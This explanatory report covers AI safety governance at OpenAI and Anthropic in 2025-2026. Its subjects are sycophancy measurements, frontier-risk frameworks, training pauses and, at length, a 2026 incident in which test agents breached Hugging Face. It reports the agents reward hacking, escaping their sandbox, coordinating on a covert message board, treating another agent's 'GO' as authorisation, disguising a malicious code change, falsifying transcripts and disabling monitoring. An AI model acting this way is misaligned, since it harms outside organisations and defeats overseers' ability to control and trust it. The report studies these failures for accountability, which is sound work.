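Commercial pressure soon returned. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. In December Altman called for "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had contributed to the problem. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and the company said it had adjusted its training to keep such feedback from having too much influence. Executives also overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the next model, GPT-5.2, though Schechner and colleagues don't report that those employees had safety concerns.

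OpenAI faced another conflict between tests when it replaced ChatGPT's default model in August 2026. According to the system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), the share of responses that complied with policy in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7 per cent for the previous model to 90.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. The company released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in trials with real users, and said it would investigate the disparity. These trials were better evidence than OpenAI had for HH, since they looked for bad responses and not just for satisfied users, but the company had again given good results from live use more weight than a warning from another kind of test.

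### Later measurements of sycophancy

GPT-5, OpenAI's next main model, was clearly less sycophantic. In training, the company graded its responses for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons at length before answering. In early tests on real traffic, the main model was sycophantic 69 per cent less often with free users and 75 per cent less often with paying ones. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and a model trained on a sycophancy score may improve more on similar tests than elsewhere.

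An outside test found a smaller improvement. *PersistBench* (2026) tested models that had stored memories about a user, which OpenAI suspects can make sycophancy worse. GPT-4o failed the sycophancy test in 69.5 per cent of cases on the first attempt, compared with 36.0 per cent for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. With three attempts, the figures rose to 88.0 and 59.0 per cent. GPT-5.2 performed best, while xAI's Grok-4 failed 99.0 per cent of the time on its first attempt.

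There is little sign that sycophancy is steadily declining across the industry. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gave three successive generations of Google's Gemini models average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48, and found no statistically significant difference between the oldest and the newest. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model tested offered people more considerations in favour of their view than against it. The trend since 2024 was slightly upward, but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.136).

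Making a model less sycophantic can also make it unkind. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found them often sycophantic under an ordinary prompt. Telling the models to prioritise accuracy reduced the sycophancy, but the rate of cold responses rose from 0.9 to 15.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI had faced the same problem in August 2025, when many users complained that GPT-5 was cold and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

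Sycophancy tests can also go out of date. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), older test questions detected almost no sycophancy in recent models, but a newer test of social sycophancy still found it. On ten open-ended questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 validated the user 80 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for people, though the sample is too small for the exact figures to be reliable. OpenAI's August 2026 system card has a score for emotional reliance but no section on sycophancy, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the improvement in GPT-5 has lasted.

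### A missing test or a bad decision rule

If the main fault was a missing measurement, OpenAI has done much to repair it. It has since added a broader check, Deployment Simulation, which takes recent conversations, replaces the old model's responses with a candidate model's, and searches the new responses for new kinds of failure. In a study of GPT-5.4, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92 per cent of the time, counting only categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Such a search might well have caught the problem with HH. But somebody has to recognise a new behaviour as bad before anyone can count it, and in April 2025 Model Behavior had done that by hand.

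The other reading is that OpenAI had the information it needed and gave it too little weight. Managers wanted numbers before they would delay the launch, and the testers had none because the company had not built a test for sycophancy. Requiring numbers puts the burden of proof on whoever raises a doubt. It also makes a launch easiest to approve in the areas a company measures least, and adding a sycophancy test corrects this only for sycophancy.

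The testers look more reliable in hindsight than anyone could have known at the time. Testers may often feel that something is slightly off about a new model, and outsiders can't tell how many of those doubts proved unfounded. If any one tester could halt a release, the company might hold back many harmless updates.

Instead of either ignoring the testers or obeying them, OpenAI could have delayed HH for a few days, written some prompts like the soggy cereal cafe one and compared the responses with GG's. OpenAI gave no urgent reason for launching that week in either of its accounts. The missing test made the mistake easier, but the decision rule seems the more basic fault, because no one looked further before the release after the team responsible for the chatbot's tone gave a warning. Still, most of the later improvement came from retraining the model, which no change to the approval process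 could have replaced.

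## The Hugging Face breach and the warnings that were not connected

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone telling them to. They got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's servers by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and using login credentials that others had left exposed online. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents misbehave in much the same way weeks earlier, but the leaders who dealt with the problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. Before the GPT-4o launch, testers' doubts had at least reached the people who made the launch decision.

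The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures hacking skill. In each task, an agent has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI runs such tests to find out how dangerous a model could be and what safeguards it needs. Two models took part in the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol is available to the public. The other, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage.

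OpenAI says the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

### Who knew what, and when

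OpenAI published a long technical report on 26 August, along with a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both begin in May. The agents were supposed to work alone, but many used the same internal server to download software, and some began leaving notes there for others. The notes grew into a message board where agents shared what they had learned, including ways to get online.

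| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | OpenAI mentions no response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Agents' activity crashed the server, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the server and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
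| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an attack on its servers | It cut off the agents' access |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data had been affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | It contacted Hugging Face, and both companies saw that they were probably investigating the same attack |
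| 21 July | OpenAI had evidence that its models were responsible | It said so publicly |

The alert of 27 June is the most damaging entry. By then the responders had connected the main facts. They knew that agents in a hacking test were using the server to talk to each other and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. The shorter account mentions only the sighting in late May, so someone who read nothing else would think that a single early observation had failed to reach the right people. OpenAI also says in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in the shorter account it says they "should have".

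It is only partly true that nobody connected the warnings. The leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered, but the people on duty eight days earlier knew about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly reports that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

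OpenAI's response on 5 July was sensible if the problem was an insecure server. It took the server offline, blocked the flaws that the agents had used, removed a login that many of them shared, and told the software's maker about the vulnerability. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board. But the tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and they had a new message board later that day.

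OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board and the unauthorised internet access were available, and says that this training reinforced the habit of using improvised channels. Repairing the server could not change what the model had learned. A security engineer would naturally ask how the intruder had got in, while someone who studied model behaviour might have asked why the agents kept trying and whether they would try again. OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories" and that responding to it can require alignment, safety, security and training staff.

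Some security analysts see the breach mainly as a failure to respond to earlier incidents. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance and notes that the company's report leaves open what standards the industry should adopt.

OpenAI was also slow to discover the attack itself. Its alert on 19 July came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and it concerned OpenAI's own research systems, which the agents had attacked next. If they had stopped after Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken even longer to learn what they had done. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports from a talk OpenAI gave in August that the company found out it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face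 had already done so.

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. It did not mention the sighting in May, the alert in June or the incident of 5 July. OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o episode had a similar gap, which the company filled within a week. This time it took five weeks, but it had known of its involvement for only a day when it made the first statement, and the event was much more complicated to reconstruct. OpenAI did publicly correct some details in the meantime. For instance, it had called the research model "pre-release", and in a dated update on 28 July it explained that it had never meant to release the model. Dubach defends such corrections in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* because they preserve what a company knew at each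 stage.

### The causes OpenAI names and the choices people made

OpenAI names four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the breach. It discusses some of the human decisions involved separately, but each pattern is easier to understand alongside the decision or lapse that allowed it.

| Pattern | What the agents did | What people had done |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Tried to cheat the test instead of solving the task | Rewarded similar cheating in training without noticing it |
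| Persistence | Rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible | Included tasks that no model had ever solved, and let some agents reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow |
| Unauthorised communication | Left notes for agents that were supposed to be working separately | Connected them to the same server, at first with the same login |
| Adopted goals | Took on aims and instructions from other agents | Trained models to collaborate without making them wary enough of unauthorised instructions |

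Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found this only when it reviewed old training records after the breach. The review also showed that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

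The effect of the unsolved tasks shows up clearly in the numbers. None of OpenAI's models had ever given a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Yet those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

ExploitGym's creators had said that some of the tasks might be impossible. An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, and removing every hard task from a test of maximum ability would make little sense. But OpenAI counted the unsolved tasks during its investigation, using results from before the breach, and it could have counted them earlier or given the agents an acceptable way to report a broken task. It now says it will reward models for reporting broken tasks.

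Much of the agents' effort was also pointless. They had found a shortcut to the data they needed as proof, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scoring system to check how they got it. Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days to get around this check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The fourth pattern led agents to override their own objections. One agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that its task did not cover attacking Hugging Face, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents refused, and one called what it saw on the board "clearly unethical". The agents often recognised in their reasoning that they were crossing a boundary, so describing the breach only as a security failure would be incomplete.

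OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks. It had a good reason, since a model that refuses to attack can't show how well it attacks. But the test also ran without chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads the reasoning a model writes down as it works. OpenAI already used such monitoring on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. Monitoring without intervening doesn't lower a model's score, so the test's purpose gave no obvious reason to leave it out.

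OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding the models in its products could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the test. Both results suggest that OpenAI already had technical fixes that would have helped. This is uncertain, because the company tested them after the breach and had by then used what it learned to improve its monitors.

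The alert of 27 June is another reason for caution, because a monitoring tool had worked and people had let the run continue. Another alert in July would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company has also promised clearer rules about which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It has not said publicly who approved the restart on 7 July.

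### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the breach. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR accepted no payment, but it used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis, a benefit it valued at about $400,000.

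*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) relied on a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They had no direct access to the company's systems and could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away.

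OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them had used the message board, and roughly 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined quickly. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task but treated helping the group as worthwhile.

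The investigation also changed the explanation for the break-in. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions. Hugging Face's investigators had reached a similar view, and one of them, Adrien Carreira, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scoring system worked, because many of them had already judged their tasks impossible. Hiding the answers better would address break-ins aimed at getting solutions, but would do little to stop agents from looking for clues about the scoring.

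The quality of the evidence depended partly on what OpenAI chose to hand over. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out how incomplete this set was, OpenAI gave them 1,196 on the third visit, selected with a simple search for use of the message board. To check the larger set, the investigators tried to find the agent that had written each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

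No one could read all of this in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. In one transcript, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. The agent reviewing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model misled them on purpose. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as experiments.

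OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. One noted removal concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the research model, which is a significant gap for anyone trying to find out what caused the behaviour. The investigators also admit that they drafted the report with a concern not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their findings.

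The agreed scope was a bigger limitation than any of these. The formal period began on 26 June, although Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The alert of 27 June fell within the formal period, but the seven questions OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on covered what the agents did, not how staff responded to them. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation.

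Wijk and colleagues therefore provide good independent evidence about the agents but almost none about the people. Most of what outsiders know about who saw the warnings comes from OpenAI. METR had set a higher standard for a full inquiry, which would trace misbehaviour to its origins in training and judge whether the planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR said such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

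### Misconfigured tests at other companies

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had also breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, in incidents going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A misconfigured evaluation is one that is set up wrongly, for instance with an internet connection left open that should have been closed.

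OpenAI says its own case was different because it had tested and approved the environment, and the agents got through it by finding flaws that nobody knew about. The two explanations call for different precautions. A second person can check a test's settings before it starts, but no checklist covers an unknown flaw, so a company has to assume that any single barrier may fail and monitor what happens behind it.

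Like Amazon's "user error", the word "misconfigured" doesn't explain why one wrong setting was enough to let a model attack a real organisation, why nobody noticed sooner, or why the model behaved as it did. Better containment might have stopped the attack, but a well-aligned model would ideally have stopped by itself once it found that its target was real.

Outside testing, such as the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, complicates the matter further. Dubach notes that OpenAI described incidents involving the institute and Irregular, a security contractor, as separate from the Hugging Face breach. When a contractor or public body runs a test, it has to pass any warning to the model's developer before the developer can act on it. OpenAI's warnings in May and June did not reach the people who needed them, even though they only had to be passed on within the company.

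### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. In a statement quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he blames the breach on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". His office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

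The suit claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing. It also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

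Bonta called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 successful attacks, and no outside body has confirmed each one. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had made 27 of them public by the time of the lawsuit. The total is a poor guide to how OpenAI compares with its competitors, but the difference between 80 and 27 suggests how much the public record leaves out.

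The complaint also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI reportedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. If this is accurate, the company had improved its detection more than its ability to act on an alert. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

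OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News that California seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that every large AI developer had found. He added that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem since the breach. Anthropic's disclosures support his first point, and Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. But the fact that all the leading companies have trouble controlling their agents doesn't settle whether OpenAI responded properly to what its own staff had seen.

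The allegation about culture goes further than the published evidence. Safety culture means the shared habits and expectations that determine whether people raise, hear and act on warnings. OpenAI's account shows that its staff saw several warnings and acted on them too weakly or too late, but not that they did so for the sake of growth. An on-call engineer may have let the June run continue because of pressure to finish it, or because nobody had said that agents leaving each other notes was an emergency. The first explanation would support Bonta's claim about priorities, while the second would suggest poor training and unclear rules.

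California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits gained through the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a court treated 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it might count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

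No court has ruled on any of these allegations. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents, while the company says it has engaged constructively and will continue to do so. If the case proceeds, the state may be able to obtain internal messages and testimony about why staff let the June run continue and why the tests resumed on 7 July.

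## What safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic can stop

Stopping a running test takes less authority than stopping a product launch. OpenAI now expects its incident responders to pause a run after a severe alert, but only its chief executive, or someone he appoints, can decide whether to release a model that might be dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic have published more than their competitors about how they make such decisions, and both halted work over safety concerns in 2026.

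### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three AI abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe: biological and chemical work, cyberattacks and self-improvement. Before a release, staff test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. If the group finds that the model has crossed a danger threshold, it reviews a second report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger protections. The chief executive or his appointee makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains, but the board of directors may reverse that decision.

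The advisory group depends heavily on the executives it advises and, in Leveson's terms, has responsibility without authority. Executives appoint its members and chair for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The group settles some matters itself, such as whether the framework applies to a doubtful case, and it can ask for further tests. Employees may request a summary of its recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information, so executives who ignored its advice might have to explain themselves to staff. But OpenAI doesn't commit to publishing those recommendations.

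The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand reports. When OpenAI created it in 2024, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and several employees, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Later that year OpenAI made it independent, without Altman, under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee and the full board can delay a launch until a safety concern has been addressed. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests, so it relies partly on the executives it oversees to tell it what is wrong.

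The framework also leaves out most of the harm that chatbots are known to have done. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ten days after publishing this version, OpenAI finished rolling out the flattering GPT-4o update, which fell far below that threshold. OpenAI also removed persuasion from this version of the framework and left it to other company policies.

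The strictest rule in OpenAI's framework concerns models with "Critical" abilities, such as carrying out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets with little human direction. OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025 it had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one. By August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because GPT-6 Astra had come close to the threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). New monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power required. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later, with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted. The rule can force OpenAI to do more safety work before proceeding, but the company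 sets its own standard for adequate safeguards.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's best-known safety team, Superalignment, ran into trouble over resources. The company set it up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to use over four years. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team together (Fortune, 2025). Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days.

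Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported that the team never received the share of computing power it was promised.

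This is mostly Leike's account, and he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, to do similar work. But the report about computing power supports him on that issue, which matters more than his general complaint because a team that can't run its experiments may never produce the evidence that would justify delaying a product. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's executives still decide how much to spend on carrying it out.

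### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version, staff reported on a model's abilities and safeguards to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided together whether to go ahead. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, before acting on it. This gave one safety official a formal role in making the decision, which no member of OpenAI's advisory group has.

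The policy also contained a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An Anthropic researcher who wants to stop a training run may now have to show that the company is far enough ahead, as well as that a safeguard is missing.

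A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it, and the world may end up with more dangerous systems than if the careful company had continued. But any company can make this argument, and it holds only if that company really is more careful than its competitors.

OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's change, which affects whether to pause at all. If another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements. It must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly admit that it has lowered them and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

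There is little evidence about how Anthropic's safety staff see their influence. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he gave no specific reason for leaving. The blog thezvi, which is harshly critical of OpenAI, credits Anthropic with working hard on its safety culture, especially among technical staff, but finds that much of the company doesn't share it. That judgement is based on the blogger's conversations with employees.

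### Work the companies halted in 2026

Both companies nevertheless stopped valuable work several times in 2026.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks, announced in August | Its agents had breached Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks, announced in August | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
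| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days from September | A model in training had got past network controls |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | Internal tests had found the model unreliable |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of new advanced models | Six weeks | Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any incident |

The shelved release is the best evidence that a safety finding can stop a product. OpenAI found that the model frequently ignored instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. On 29 September it instead launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an updated version of a different model, at a fifth of Astra's price. A model that ignores instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI may have had both safety and commercial reasons to shelve it. The decision would be stronger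 evidence of safety staff's authority if the model had been popular in trials, as the flattering version of GPT-4o was.

The training pauses set OpenAI back more obviously, but at least two of them followed an escape. The September pause came after the escape cited in California's lawsuit, in which a model in training got online through a flaw in the network's settings and staff allegedly took two hours to stop it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's safeguards since then. They include a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's further output within 35 seconds of receiving a stop command. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team adding its own off switch. This would help if the September delay was technical. It would have saved little time if staff spent most of the two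 hours deciding what to do, because the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the command.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI also proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a detailed, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks. Operators in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls full safety cases "aspirational" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

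Such a requirement would make the people who wanted to continue show that it was safe to do so. The GPT-4o testers failed to prevail because the burden of proof was on them, and they had no numbers to support their doubt. Somebody would still have to judge the safety argument, and an executive with a launch date to meet may accept a weak one.

### The cost of pausing alone

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have acknowledged that the September pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position. In a blog post described in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they asked for standards shared by all developers, so that careful ones wouldn't fall behind. They proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, and a requirement that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

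OpenAI says it had to decide to pause without knowing whether other companies were applying comparable standards. Anthropic told TechCrunch about its own six-week delay, which suggests that OpenAI wasn't alone in slowing down. But each company paused for its own reasons, without an agreement between them, and either can resume when it likes.

The proposed measure also has problems. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one-half would have a perplexity of 2, and one that gave it a quarter would have a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its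 published figures on its own internal code, which outsiders can't check. Altman and Brockman also left open who would enforce the limits. Until somebody does, a company whose safety team recommends stopping will have to weigh that advice against the fear that another company will carry on.

### Robinson's argument against trial and error

David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. He argued in The Atlantic that new rules would not be enough, because the company's culture was broken.

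Robinson criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's summary, he argued that this practice allows occasional failures, which become more serious as models become more capable. He also cited a warning from Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. If that is possible, iterative deployment may fail when it matters most, because nobody would be able to strengthen the safeguards and try again.

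Robinson wanted AI companies to plan as slowly and carefully as the people who run nuclear plants and busy airports, and to build in similar "layers of redundancy", according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Nuclear plants have backup systems so that one mistake or broken part doesn't cause a disaster. Robinson contrasted this with two recent lapses. OpenAI had reported the September escape, in which an alarm worked but the automatic shutdown didn't. Anthropic had admitted that wrong settings had accidentally switched off some of its safeguards. Robinson attributed such errors to a fast, flexible way of working. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

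According to Mint, he wants AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, and researchers to develop new science to ensure that more capable models will behave safely when nobody is watching. The need for new science limits the comparison with nuclear power. Reactor engineers can plan for many failures because they understand the physics, but Robinson said of alignment that "we don't know how". Backup systems might contain a misbehaving model for a while, but researchers would still need to find out why it misbehaves.

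OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The August and September pauses show that the company does sometimes stop, but they also fit Robinson's complaint that it learns from failures after they happen. GPT-6.1 Astra supports OpenAI's case better, because the company found the fault before the public had the model.

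Some of Robinson's former colleagues also responded, in an exchange that thezvi reproduces. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct" and said that practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer sufficient. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon defended iterative deployment as a "massive success". He argued that if AI has now become too dangerous to develop much further, people will have learned this through iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, argued more usefully that companies should release systems to learn what they can't learn otherwise, but that releasing a product with a known flaw only speeds up the release. By that standard, the GPT-4o update was a poor use of trial and error, since some testers had already noticed something was wrong.

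California's attorney general makes a similar charge about OpenAI's culture in his lawsuit, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Robinson's account carries more weight on this point because he saw launches from the inside. But he chose to leave, and some colleagues who stayed may remember the same decisions differently.

### The dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers, at least two of whom worked on safety. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The newspaper named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and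 Mikita Balesni, but OpenAI did not confirm the names.

All three had posted regularly about the dangers of AI in the weeks before. On 10 September Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10 per cent. The next day Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

The timing raised the suspicion that OpenAI was punishing critics. The BBC understood that it had dismissed them over the information and not for raising safety concerns, according to KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*. Korbak's post gives this some support, since it shows that he at least felt free to criticise the company in public. But OpenAI didn't describe the information in its statement or say whether it concerned a danger, so outsiders can't judge whether the breach was serious or the punishment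 fair.

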